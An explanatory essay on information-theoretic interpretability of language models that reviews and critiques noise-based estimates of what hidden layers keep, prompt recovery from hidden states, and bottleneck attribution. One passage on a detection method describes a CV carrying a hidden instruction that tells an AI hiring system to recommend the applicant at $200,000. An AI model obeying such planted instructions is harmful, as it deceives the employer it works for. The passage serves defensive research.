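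### BERT and three networks without pre-training

In their main comparison, Guan and colleagues tested four architectures on SST-2 and two other tasks. In CoLA, the network classifies English sentences as linguistically acceptable or not, and in QQP it classifies pairs of Quora questions by whether they mean the same thing. The CoLA results are reported as the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing.

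| Model | SST-2 (accuracy) | CoLA (Matthews correlation) | QQP (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.23% | 0.611 | 91.29% |
| Transformer | 82.45% | 0.156 | 76.37% |
| LSTM | 84.86% | 0.130 | 86.58% |
| CNN | 82.00% | 0.099 | 80.99% |

They first looked at the hidden state that feeds the final prediction. For BERT, this is the last layer's vector at a special marker used for classification. In their example sentences from all three tasks, this vector separated important words from stopwords (common words, such as "the", that have little meaning of their own). They then sampled 100 sentences from each dataset and counted the words each model used most often. On SST-2, BERT's list featured words such as "film", "little" and "comedy", while the other three models' lists featured "and", "the" and "a".

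This count is the broadest evidence in the paper. The lists suggest that BERT filters out stopwords and the other models do not. They do not show that the others focus on stopwords, because "and", "the" and "a" are so common that they would top the list of any network that used all words equally. The count also needs a cut-off for σ below which a word counts as used, and Guan and colleagues do not give one.

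In the example sentences, the LSTM and the CNN tended to use runs of neighbouring words, whereas BERT and the Transformer used several separate pieces. On CoLA, the LSTM used almost the whole sentence. Guan and colleagues suggest that its recurrent structure makes it hard to filter out scattered noisy words, but judging whether a sentence is acceptable may well require most of its words. The LSTM also barely learned the task, scoring 0.130, so its map is weak evidence of how a competent LSTM would do it.

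The layer-by-layer comparison used a sentence that begins "rare bird has more than enough charm" and contains "memorable". In every model except the CNN, the information decreased from layer to layer.

- BERT lost words such as "to" and "it" first. In its last layers it also lost "enough", and it kept most of the words that express the sentiment, including "charm" and "memorable".
- The Transformer kept "memorable" too, but did not separate "to" from a meaningful word such as "bird".
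- The LSTM gradually narrowed to the first part of the sentence and lost "memorable".
- The CNN showed no steady decrease, because its four sets of filters work side by side on the embeddings. Each set picked out important stretches of a different length.

The Transformer, the LSTM and the CNN have accuracies within three percentage points of each other on SST-2, but their maps look quite different. Guan and colleagues take this as a sign that models with similar accuracy can work differently inside.

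They also tracked the estimated mutual information in BERT and the LSTM during training. It stayed fairly stable in BERT, with some adjustment in the last few layers, but in the LSTM it rose and then fell. They interpret the LSTM's pattern as the network first passing on as much of the input as it can and later discarding what the task doesn't need.

Part of the contrast arises because BERT started with pre-trained parameters and the LSTM with random ones. The LSTM's word embeddings also started random, so their size could change during training. If they grew, each word could tolerate more noise, and the estimate would fall even if the network discarded no more information.

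### The attributes of "unhappiness"

Guan and colleagues examined which aspects of a word each layer uses, taking "unhappiness" in the phrase "domestic tension and unhappiness" as their example. They collected concepts that the word belongs to, such as "negative emotion" and "noun", from the Microsoft Concept Graph, a database of concepts and their members, and corrected errors by hand. For each concept c, they computed the score r = A_i − A_c, where A_i compares "unhappiness" with random words and A_c does the same for the concept's average word. A low r means the hidden state barely distinguishes "unhappiness" from other words in the concept.

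Suppose, as an invented example, that the average squared distance from the embedding of "unhappiness" is 8 for negative-emotion words, 16 for nouns and 20 for random words. If the scores use probabilities from the fitted Gaussian noise, each log-probability falls by the squared distance divided by 2σ².

| σ | A_i | A_c, negative emotion | r, negative emotion | A_c, noun | r, noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
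| 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

In all four models, r fell from layer to layer, and Guan and colleagues conclude that later layers rely more on the concepts. In BERT, the LSTM and the CNN, r was lowest for "negative emotion", the concept most useful for judging sentiment, and higher for broad groups such as "noun". BERT separated the concepts best. In the LSTM and the CNN, the largest r was more than 1.2 times the smallest. The Transformer hardly separated them, and Guan and colleagues suggest this may explain its poor accuracy.

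If the probabilities do come from the fitted Gaussian, r falls only because σ grows. The separation between concepts also has a simpler explanation. In the table, r for nouns stays twice as large as r for negative emotion when σ doubles. This ratio depends only on the distances between embeddings, so it would be the same at every layer. BERT's better separation would then be evidence that its pre-trained embeddings place "unhappiness" close to other words of negative emotion, not that its layers make better use of the concept.

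### Which conclusions about BERT the data support

Guan and colleagues say BERT performs well because it discards meaningless words in its first layers, makes reasonable use of word attributes, and changes little during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to a task. The accuracy table shows that BERT performed better than the other three networks, but not why. BERT also differed from them in pre-training, and no experiment changed what BERT discards and then measured its accuracy.

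The count over 100 sentences supports the narrower claim that BERT's final vector on SST-2 favours meaningful words over stopwords more than the other networks' final vectors do. The order in which BERT's layers discard words comes from one example sentence, and the attribute result comes from one word, so other sentences could give different results.

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) raised a related objection in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, that Guan and colleagues "lack a quantitative evaluation". They evaluated their own method, a form of bottleneck attribution, by removing the highest-scoring words and recording how far BERT's confidence fell. They compared it with integrated gradients, LIME (which fits a simple model around one prediction) and random scores, but not with the input-noise estimate, so their experiment does not fill this gap. Adding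 the estimate to the comparison would only partly fill it, because the test measures which words the prediction depends on, not which words the hidden state keeps.

### DeepNLPVis: from single words to phrases

Xiting Wang, an author of the 2019 paper, and colleagues built DeepNLPVis, a visual tool based on the same idea, which they describe in *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Before building it, they surveyed 38 developers of language models, and 78.9 per cent said existing tools made it difficult to find problems in the training data.

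The tool adds noise to a word's hidden vector at a chosen layer, h(w_i), where the original method adds it to the input embedding. It then measures the change in the final prediction. This moves the question from what a layer keeps about the input to what the prediction takes from that layer. For a choice between two classes, P and Q, let y be the model's score for P as a share of the two scores. The tool computes

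Δ_i = E[φ(h(w_i) + ε_i) − y] / σ_y,

where φ stands for the remaining layers, ε_i is Gaussian noise and σ_y is the standard deviation of y. The size of Δ_i is the word's contribution, and its sign is the word's polarity. If disturbing a word raises the score for P, the word must have been counting towards Q. The tool treats words with a Δ_i between −0.02 and 0.02 as irrelevant to the choice, and users can change this margin. For texts longer than about 300 characters, Li and colleagues found that 0.03 to 0.05 worked better.

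The sign can mislead, because the noise is as likely to push the score up as down. A simple logistic classifier, for example, adds up evidence from the words and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A total of 2 gives a score of 0.88. If noise on any one word moves the total to 0 or 4 with equal probability, the score becomes 0.50 or 0.98, and the average falls to 0.74. The average also falls this way for a word that counted against the prediction, so every word would get the polarity of the predicted class. Real networks do not behave this simply, since the tool found words of opposite polarity within one sentence. Still, the sign is most reliable when the noise acts like deleting the word.

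Li and colleagues also added two ways of showing how words combine:

- **Phrases.** For each word w_i, the tool estimates how much information its hidden vector has about every input word w_j, MI(w_j; h(w_i)). Together these numbers form the word's context vector. Neighbouring words that have absorbed information from each other have similar context vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups them into phrases. In one example it found "the original" at layer 4 and "a good movie" at layer 7.
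- **Links between distant words.** The tool estimates the mutual information between one word's vector at one layer and another word's vector at the next. In the same example, such a link runs from "n't" to "good", and "good" becomes negative at layer 6.

In one case study, a developer used the tool to examine a BERT model with an accuracy of 93.23 per cent on SST-2. The word "superficial" counted as negative until the last layer, where it turned positive. The training data contained "a superficial way" with a positive label and "the superficial way" with a negative one. The word "dvd" was strongly negative at every layer because it occurred in 39 negative sentences and only 14 positive ones. The developer corrected the conflicting labels for "superficial" and one other word, deleted "dvd" and "subconscious" from the data, and fine-tuned the model again. The retrained model correctly classified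 eight sentences that it had previously got wrong.

The developer also noticed that words such as "love", "little" and "bad" contributed little in the last two layers, and inserted a small trainable module, called an adapter, into the last four layers. Accuracy rose to 93.92 per cent, which corresponds to 819 correct answers out of the 872 validation sentences, only six more than before. Li and colleagues tested the adapter only on a model that had gone through the diagnosis, and a gain this small could be due to chance. The corrected labels are stronger evidence that the tool is useful, since anyone can check them. A simple count of words and labels would also have flagged "dvd", but would not have shown that the model relied on it.

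A second developer compared BERT with an LSTM that used pre-trained input vectors. Both correctly classified a review as negative even though it contained the phrase "was the best the contest received". In BERT, the phrase was positive at layer 6 and became negative at layer 7, when information from the word "if" at the start of the sentence reached it. The LSTM's prediction depended mainly on strongly negative words such as "reject" and "bad".

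In 2019, Guan and colleagues named "film" and "little" among the words that BERT uses for prediction on SST-2. In the case study, which used the measure of Li and colleagues, the contribution of "film" fell steeply after layer 10, and "little" contributed less than the developer expected. These results can both be true, because the earlier one counts how often BERT used a word and the later one averages how much the word affected the prediction.

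### Counting knowledge points in distilled networks

Zhang and colleagues extended the count of visual concepts in distilled networks from images to words and renamed the counted units "knowledge points". People first marked the words relevant to the task, such as words that express sentiment in SST-2. The remaining words were the background, and the margin b was again 0.2.

The experiments compared two BERT networks on SST-2 and on SQuAD, a set of questions about short texts. One network was trained to imitate a pre-trained BERT, and the other was trained only on the task's examples. The table gives the average number of knowledge points per input in the last hidden layer.

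| Task | Network | Relevant words | Background words | Relevant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Imitating | 8.46 | 10.24 | 0.48 |
| SQuAD | Own examples only | 3.58 | 10.55 | 0.29 |
| SST-2 | Imitating | 1.31 | 1.13 | 0.53 |
| SST-2 | Own examples only | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.39 |

On both tasks, the imitating network had about twice as many knowledge points among the relevant words. Zhang and colleagues had also expected it to have fewer among the background words, but on SST-2 it had more. They explain that the pre-trained network encoded far more than the task needed and that the imitating network copied some of the excess. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because either outcome for background words now fits it. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of distillation from the effect of learning from a network that encodes more information, because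 the imitated network was pre-trained.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

No published study appears to have applied the input-noise estimate to a language model released in 2025 or 2026. One reason may be the amount of computation, since the method runs a separate optimisation for every sentence and layer. Li and colleagues had to compute their measures for the training set in advance, and they expected their displays to become cluttered for models with dozens of layers and texts of hundreds or thousands of words.

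The closest recent relative is a security method. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, add a small amount of Gaussian noise to the embeddings of a passage and estimate how much information about that noise reaches the model's output. They approximate the model near the given input by a linear function with matrix A, where the output has noise of its own, and compute

I = ½ log det(I + τAAᵀ).

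On the right-hand side, I is the identity matrix and τ is the variance of the added noise. This method fixes the amount of noise in advance, whereas Guan and colleagues search for the amount that a hidden state can tolerate. A passage with no effect on the output therefore scores zero, while the input-noise estimate would return an unbounded σ for it. The matrix A also covers every direction in the embedding, so the method can detect when a model ignores most of a word's dimensions.

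In one example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, telling an AI system to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The hidden instruction contributes an estimated 82 bits to the system's recommendation, compared with 27 bits from the employer's criteria. Štorek and colleagues tested the method on six models, including versions of Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS, and it caught nearly all the attacks and leaks of private data in three sets of tests. The 2019 work lacked this kind of quantitative evidence, but the evidence concerns the output and doesn't show what the hidden states keep.

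*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) also defines a word's information by its influence on the output. The paper uses Llama 3.2-1B, a small model from 2024. It compares the model's output when a word is present with a baseline that stands in for blank input, and averages the difference over 150 queries.

Hidden states are the subject of *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information* (2025), which uses no noise and instead measures how well each token, a word or piece of a word, can be recovered from a sentence's vector E. It proves that

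I(S;E) ≥ Σ I(t_i;E) + H(t_1, …, t_n) − Σ H(t_i),

where S is the sentence and t_1, …, t_n are its tokens. The last two terms correct for the overlap between tokens that help to predict each other. The bound avoids the assumption of Guan and colleagues that words are independent given the hidden state, but it can still miss information that lies only in a combination of words. In the earlier example, where the hidden state encodes only whether "It was good", "It wasn't bad" or another such sentence is favourable, the bound is 0 bits and the true value is 1.

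## What the estimate means when the network loses nothing

Guan and colleagues found that the estimated information about a sentence fell from layer to layer in BERT, the Transformer and the LSTM. The exact mutual information between text and hidden states cannot fall like this in the kind of Transformer behind most current chatbots. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost always lead to different hidden states in these models, so an ideal observer could work out the prompt from any layer. A falling estimate in such a model must therefore have a cause other than lost information, which we can derive from the loss that the method minimises.

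### The injectivity theorem

The theorem concerns decoder-only Transformers, in which the vector at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. The vector at the last position therefore depends on the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from it. Let r(u) be this vector in the last layer when the prompt is u. Then, with probability one,

if u ≠ u′, then r(u) ≠ r(u′).

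A function that never gives two inputs the same output is injective. The probability refers to the random numbers that developers use as a model's starting parameters. The theorem has four conditions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum length of a prompt are finite.
- The embeddings have at least four dimensions, and every layer has at least one attention head.
- Every operation in the model is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it exactly around any point. The smooth activation functions GELU and SiLU qualify, but max(0, x) does not, because it has a corner. All 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3, use functions that qualify.
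- The starting parameters come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' final vectors, ‖r(u) − r(u′)‖², as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. To rule out the first case, it is enough to find one set of parameters that gives the two prompts different vectors. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, one can switch off all the layers and give the two last positions or tokens different embeddings. If they differ only earlier, one can set an attention head to copy information from the first differing position to the last. Random starting parameters therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts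 the same vector. Since there are finitely many possible pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair shares a vector is also zero.

A gradient-descent step is also a real-analytic function of the parameters. Except on a set with no volume, it stretches and bends the parameter space without flattening any region. Parameters that had a density before the step therefore still have one afterwards, and the step has zero probability of moving them onto the set where two prompts collide.

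Someone could break the conditions deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. Rounding the parameters to a few bits also breaks them. The proof covers only decoder-only Transformers. None of the networks in the 2019 experiments, including BERT, is one, so the proof does not settle whether they lost information. The proof also covers untrained models, so keeping all the information about a prompt is not evidence that a model has learned anything.

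### Six bits at every layer

Suppose a prompt has three positions, and each independently holds one of four equally likely words. There are 64 possible prompts, so H(X) = log₂ 64 = 6 bits. An injective network maps them to 64 different hidden states at every layer. Each state corresponds to only one prompt, so H(X|S) is 0 and I(X;S) is 6 bits at every layer. The discarded information, as Guan and colleagues define it, is also at its minimum for every prompt at every layer.

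The theorem applies only to the points in embedding space that represent tokens. If any point can be an input, the network can lose information, because no continuous function can map 3,072 numbers to 768 without giving some inputs the same output. The input-noise estimate samples from this larger space, most of which doesn't correspond to any text.

### How far apart the hidden states are

Two vectors can differ by an amount too small to matter, so Nikolaou and colleagues also measured distances. They ran 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and other text through six language models, comparing about 5 billion pairs of last-position vectors in each layer they tested. They counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. The table gives the smallest distances for four of the models.

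| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories 33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The distances increase with depth, but this does not show that later layers make prompts easier to tell apart, because raw distances, like raw gradients, also increase when a layer only scales up its hidden state.

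In a harder test, the researchers took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. This gave more than 343 billion pairs each for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, again without a collision. They also found no collisions in models whose weights they had rounded to four bits, a case the proof does not cover. The largest of these models had 70 billion parameters.

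The closest pairs in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were mostly snippets of code that differed only by extra line breaks at the end. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) had already proved, in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, that when a prompt ends in a repeated token, adding one more repetition changes the last vector less and less as the prompt grows, provided that the effect of position fades with distance. Eventually the change is too small for the computer's number format to represent, and the model can no longer respond differently to the two prompts. In one of their tests, Gemini 1.5 had to copy the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero, and it was starting to answer "one" by the time the row reached about 300 digits.

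The two theorems are compatible because the injectivity theorem guarantees a difference in exact arithmetic but not a minimum size for it. The 2024 theorem describes prompts for which the difference shrinks towards zero.

### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its hidden states. It needs the model and the vectors at every position in one layer.

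1. At the first position, try one token after another until the model produces the observed vector.
2. Keep that token and do the same at the second position, where the vector depends only on the first two tokens.
3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes at most T × V trials. In practice it takes far fewer, because SIPIT uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. In a test on GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 twenty-token prompts in an average of 28 seconds each, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tried tokens in random order. SIPIT also works if the observed vectors contain errors, as long as each error is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidate vectors at that position.

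The vector at the last position is in principle enough to identify the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient way to do this to future work. Two studies from 2026 show how much it matters whether one has only that vector or the vectors at all positions.

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) reconstructed prompts from the vectors at every position in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Their method adjusts an embedding freely until the model's vector matches the observed one, and only then looks for the nearest tokens. It recovered 66.9 per cent of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5 per cent with twice as many steps and five times as many candidate tokens. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts used to compare the two methods. Most failures involved common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings are so close together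 that a small error was enough to select the wrong one.

Recovery from a single vector is much less successful. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained decoders to reconstruct a text from the last layer's vector at the last position. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the decoder identified 34.8 per cent of the tokens in 16-token texts but only 5.3 per cent in 512-token texts. A small untrained Transformer scored 4.7 per cent at the longer length. Vector size does not explain the low scores, because 95.4 per cent of tokens could be recovered from 256-token texts when Badger trained a Transformer specifically to store text in one vector. Badger distinguishes between being invertible in principle, which is true of almost every model over a finite set of texts, and being invertible with a realistic amount of computation.

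### The 2019 loss as a free energy

What does the input-noise estimate measure, if not lost information? The derivation below starts from the loss of Guan and colleagues and goes beyond what their paper states. Multiplying the loss by K, the number of dimensions in an embedding, gives

K·L(σ) = E[U(x̃)] − Σ K log σ_i, with U(x̃) = ‖Φ(x̃) − s‖² / (λσ_S²).

Let q be the distribution of the noisy input x̃. Its entropy H(q) is Σ K log σ_i plus a constant, so

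K·L(σ) = E[U(x̃)] − H(q) + constant.

An average energy minus an entropy is what physicists call a free energy, here with the temperature set to 1. Statisticians minimise the same expression, under the name variational free energy, to fit a simple distribution to a complicated one. The complicated distribution here is

p(x̃|s) = exp(−U(x̃)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the total probability 1. Inserting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives

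KL(q‖p) = E[U(x̃)] − H(q) + log Z.

Z does not depend on σ, so minimising the 2019 loss finds the independent Gaussian noise, centred on the actual sentence, closest to p.

The distribution p has a concrete interpretation. Suppose an observer measures the hidden state with an instrument that adds a Gaussian error of variance v to every coordinate, and the reading is s. If the input were x̃, the probability density of this reading would be proportional to exp(−‖Φ(x̃) − s‖²/2v). If the observer also considered all points in embedding space equally likely beforehand, which is called a flat prior, Bayes' rule would make the probability of x̃ proportional to the same expression. It matches p exactly when

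v = λσ_S²/2.

The method therefore approximates the uncertainty about the input that remains after a noisy reading of the hidden state. λ sets the resolution of the reading. At λ = 0.02, the typical error is a tenth of σ_S. In the linear layer worked by hand earlier, with s = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ and λσ_S² = 2, the typical error is 1. An error of 1 in s corresponds to an error of 0.5 in x₁ or 2 in x₂, the same values the loss gave for σ.

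If a network loses nothing, a falling estimate means that an observer who reads each layer with some error could locate the embeddings less precisely from later layers. The data-processing inequality does not force this precision to fall, because the error in reading one layer is not passed to the next. Suppose one layer holds (x₁, 0.001x₂) and the next multiplies the second coordinate by 1,000. An observer whose reading has an error of 0.1 learns almost nothing about x₂ from the first of these layers and a good deal from the second. A falling estimate therefore reflects how a network scales differences between inputs, and it can occur even when no information is lost.

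### Words are isolated points

Under the flat prior, every point in embedding space is a possible input, but a vocabulary occupies only tens or hundreds of thousands of points. In a simple example, a layer passes on a one-dimensional embedding unchanged, and the vocabulary has three equally likely words: "good" at 0, "great" at 0.5 and "dull" at 4. The actual word is "good". The table compares the entropy the method would report with the uncertainty of an observer who knows the input must be one of the three words.

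| σ | Entropy of the fitted noise (bits) | Uncertainty about the word (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | −1.27 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 3.05 | 1.28 |

The reported entropy rises by 3.3 bits between the first two rows, although the observer can identify the word in both cases. With 768 dimensions, the same tenfold increase in σ would add about 2,550 bits, even though 17 bits are enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of 128,000. The entropy reflects real uncertainty about the text only at σ = 0.5, where the observer can no longer reliably tell "good" from "great".

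The flat prior also ignores context. After "It is very", an observer who knows English would expect an adjective, so they would need less information from the hidden state to identify the word.

### Words that compensate for each other

The earlier example s = x₁ + x₂ showed that fitting separate noise to each word misses uncertainty that the words share. If x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, and the reading of s has a typical error of 0.1, we can calculate exactly what the observer knows and compare it with what the fitted noise implies.

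| | Standard deviation left in each word | Information about x₁ | Information about both words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted noise | 0.10 | 3.3 bits | 6.6 bits |
| Exact calculation | 0.71 | 0.5 bits | 3.8 bits |

The hidden state determines only the sum x₁ + x₂, but the fitted noise is small enough to make it look as if the state determines each word quite precisely. The inputs consistent with the hidden state form a long, narrow ridge, along which x₁ increases as x₂ decreases. Independent noise forms a round cloud, and minimising KL(q‖p) keeps that cloud within the width of the ridge, because the divergence heavily penalises noise that lands where p is almost zero.

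For linear layers, the entropy of the fitted noise is never higher than that of p, so this error always makes the hidden state appear more informative than it is. Adding up exact word entropies makes it appear less informative, as in the earlier example with "It was good" and "It wasn't bad".

In an injective network, changing one real word cannot exactly cancel the effect of changing another. Suppose two words each take one of the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the network computes s = x₁ + 4x₂. The sixteen pairs give sixteen different values of s, so the exact value identifies both words. A noisy reading of s may still confuse (3, 0), where s is 3, with (0, 1), where s is 4. Both words differ between these pairs, so a method that varies one word at a time would miss the confusion.

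### Noise centred on the actual sentence

The fitted noise is always centred on the actual embeddings, although the inputs consistent with the hidden state may lie mostly to one side of them or in a different region altogether. Ma and colleagues make the same choice in their method for images, and justify it by assuming that the layer is almost linear over the small range they explore.

The assumption fails for s = max(0, x − 3) at x = 0, the case where adding noise revealed a dependence that the gradient did not show. Every x below 3 gives the same hidden state, so with a flat prior the possible inputs have no lower limit. The fit still stopped at σ ≈ 2.72 because the noise is symmetrical, so widening it to reach lower values would also push x above 3 more often.

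The centre of the noise also matters when separate regions of input lead to the same state. If s = |x| and the actual input is 3, then −3 would give the same state, so the observer has one extra bit of uncertainty. Noise wide enough to reach −3 would also cover the values in between, which give different states. If the reading is precise, the fitted noise therefore stays close to 3, and the estimate misses the extra bit. Similarly, if a layer represented "not bad" and "good" in almost the same way, noise centred on one phrase could miss the other.

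### Choosing a resolution

Because a larger λ raises every score, a statement such as "layer 6 discards more than layer 5" is always relative to the resolution set by λ. In an injective network, shrinking λ brings the uncertainty about the actual words arbitrarily close to zero at every layer, while the fitted entropy falls without limit. The 2019 paper gives no principle for choosing λ. Ma and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues face the same choice when they limit how far the hidden state can move.

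Differences between scores are less sensitive to this choice. Ma and colleagues define concentration as the average entropy of an image's background pixels minus the average entropy of the pixels showing the object. For a linear layer, changing λ shifts both averages equally, so the difference stays the same.

Dividing by σ_S² remains useful because the effect of noise depends on the scale of the hidden states. *DeepInvert* (2026), which tests attacks that recover text from deliberately obscured hidden states, applied one defence to two models. The added noise had an average size of 0.056 in both. The hidden states had an average size of 0.366 in LLaMA3-8B and 0.084 in Qwen3.5-27B, which is 6.5 and 1.5 times the size of the noise, respectively. The attack was less successful on Qwen, where the noise was proportionally larger.

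λ would have a clearer meaning if it were compared with the distance between candidate vectors. A researcher could raise λ until the observer began to confuse one word with another, and report that value. A word that the observer could identify only from a very precise reading would have a low value, however much empty embedding space surrounded it.

### Which words an observer could confuse

A simple first step would be to compare σ_i with the distances between embeddings. If another word's embedding is a distance d from the actual one, the chance that the noise produces a point closer to the other word is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds d/(2σ_i). This is 16 per cent at d = 2σ_i, 2.3 per cent at d = 4σ_i, and about 3 in 10 million at d = 10σ_i. Even if 50,000 words were exactly 10σ_i away, the chance of landing closer to any of them would be at most 1.4 per cent. A map could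 then show which words remain possible given the hidden state at the chosen resolution, instead of shades of σ with no natural scale.

Słowikowski and Majewski found that common function words lie in a crowded part of GPT-2's embedding space. At the same σ, "the" might therefore be confused with "and" while a rare name remained identifiable. Anyone who interprets the scores as evidence that a layer discards function words first would need to account for this crowding.

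The comparison is still approximate, because σ_i averages over all directions in the embedding. A layer may respond strongly to most directions and hardly at all to the one that separates two particular words. A direct test would put each candidate word w in position i, run the layers, and give it the probability

p(w|s) ∝ p(w) exp(−‖Φ(x with w at position i) − s‖² / (λσ_S²)),

where p(w) is the probability of the word in that context. The entropy of this distribution is zero when the observer can identify the word, and it can never exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary's size. The calculation needs one run per candidate, about 32,000 for Mistral 7B and 128,000 for Llama 3.1 8B. It would remove the flat prior and the assumption that noise is equal in all directions, though it would still miss changes in which several words compensate for one another.

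### Information too fine for later layers

A defender of the 2019 method could reply that later layers can't use every difference a hidden state preserves. If two prompts' hidden states differ only in the sixth decimal place and no later layer responds to that difference, the information is lost for practical purposes, and a measure with limited resolution is the right one. The repeated-token prompts of Barbero and colleagues are the clearest support for this reply, because the computer's rounding can erase the difference between them.

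The strength of the reply depends on which hidden state we measure. It is strong for the single vector at the last position, because Badger's trained decoders recovered about one token in twenty of a long text from that vector. It is weaker when the hidden state includes the vectors at every position, from which SIPIT recovered every prompt in its tests. Guan and colleagues joined the vectors at all positions for their layer-by-layer maps, the ones in which information appears to fall. But SIPIT can rerun the model thousands of times to test its guesses, and a later layer cannot, so exact recovery does not prove that later layers can access every word in practice.

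Adding noise to real hidden states tests the reply more directly. If the details that identify a prompt were too fine for later layers to use, noise could erase them with little effect on the prediction. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested 1,536 forms of Gaussian noise on single last-position vectors. An attacker who knew the form of the noise then tried to pick the right prompt from a bank of candidates, which numbered 50,000 in the main set-up. No form of noise kept the prompt even moderately private while leaving the predictions moderately accurate. This is evidence against the reply for the prompt as a whole. However, picking one prompt out of 50,000 takes only about 16 bits of information, so the attacker can succeed even if much of the detail about individual words can't be recovered.

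The 2019 loss also has a different resolution from the later layers. It allows the same error in every direction of the hidden state, but the prediction is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Bell measures this sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix F. A small change δ in the hidden state changes the predicted distribution by a KL divergence of about ½δᵀFδ. Replacing the squared distance with this expression would tie the resolution to the prediction, so the score would measure what the prediction depends on instead of what a layer contains.

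Even that correction would hold only for small changes. In a middle layer of Mistral 7B, Bell removed the part of the hidden state that lay along the 128 directions to which the prediction was most sensitive, and the predicted distribution moved by only 0.06 nats. Keeping only that part moved the predictions of this and two larger models by 5 to 10 nats. In the GPT-2 models the pattern was reversed. The directions in which a little noise changes the prediction most therefore don't always carry most of the information needed for the prediction.

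## Adding noise inside the network while keeping the prediction

Bottleneck attribution adds noise to a hidden layer and uses the prediction to decide how much noise is acceptable. A part of the layer scores close to zero if it can become pure noise while the model still labels "It is very funny" as positive, and scores high if it must stay largely intact. Schulz and colleagues developed the method for image networks, and Jiang and colleagues adapted it to BERT the same year. The scores have a natural zero, which the entropies of the input-noise estimate lack. However, each score is for the vector at one position in the layer, and that vector can hold information about several words.

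### Mixing a hidden state with noise

Let R be the hidden state of the chosen layer. Schulz and colleagues first run a sample of inputs through the network to estimate the mean μ_R and standard deviation σ_R of every number in R. They then replace R with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε, with ε ~ N(μ_R, σ_R²).

The mask λ has a value between 0 and 1 for every number in R. (It is unrelated to the λ in the loss of Guan and colleagues.) The next layer receives the original number where λ is 1 and only noise where λ is 0.

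The later layers learned to work with values in a certain range, and adding noise to the full signal would push values outside it, so the formula weakens the signal as it adds noise. A number that the mask replaces completely still has its usual mean and spread, but the match is imperfect when the number is only partly replaced. For example, if λ is 0.5 for every input, the mixture has half the usual variance.

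The mask minimises

L = L_CE + β L_I.

L_CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the target label when Z replaces R. L_I measures how much information about R Z retains, summed over the layer. Together they form the information bottleneck objective, with cross-entropy in place of I(Y;Z). The substitution works because I(Y;Z) is at least H(Y) minus the average cross-entropy, so reducing the cross-entropy raises a lower bound on I(Y;Z). The network's own parameters stay fixed.

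### Fitting the mask to one input

For one sentence and one layer, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Write each value of the mask as λ = 1/(1 + e^(−α)) and start at α = 5. This gives λ ≈ 0.993, so almost the whole signal passes.
2. Make ten copies of the hidden state, mix each with different noise, and run the remaining layers.
3. Compute the loss and adjust every α with Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm, at a learning rate of 1.
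4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten adjustments, or 100 noisy runs in total.
5. Compute the information that passes through each number, and add these amounts up over the vector at each position.

The search runs for only ten steps. When successive gradients are similar, Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, so α can fall from 5 to about −5, where λ is 0.007. The result also varies slightly from run to run because the noise is random.

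Schulz and colleagues also trained a second network to predict the mask. Its input is the hidden states from several depths of the original network, taken during a first pass without noise. The predicted mask then controls the noise in a second pass. Once trained, the second network needs no optimisation for each new input. But it did worse than individually fitted masks in most of their tests, and they recommend fitting a mask to each input.

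### An upper bound on the information that passes

I(R;Z) is the average of KL(P(Z|R)‖P(Z)) over the values of R. Since P(Z) is too hard to compute, Schulz and colleagues replace it with the reference distribution Q(Z) = N(μ_R, σ_R²), which treats all the numbers in the layer as independent.

To find the error this causes, split the logarithm inside the mutual information:

log [p(z|r)/p(z)] = log [p(z|r)/q(z)] − log [p(z)/q(z)].

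Averaging both sides over r and z gives

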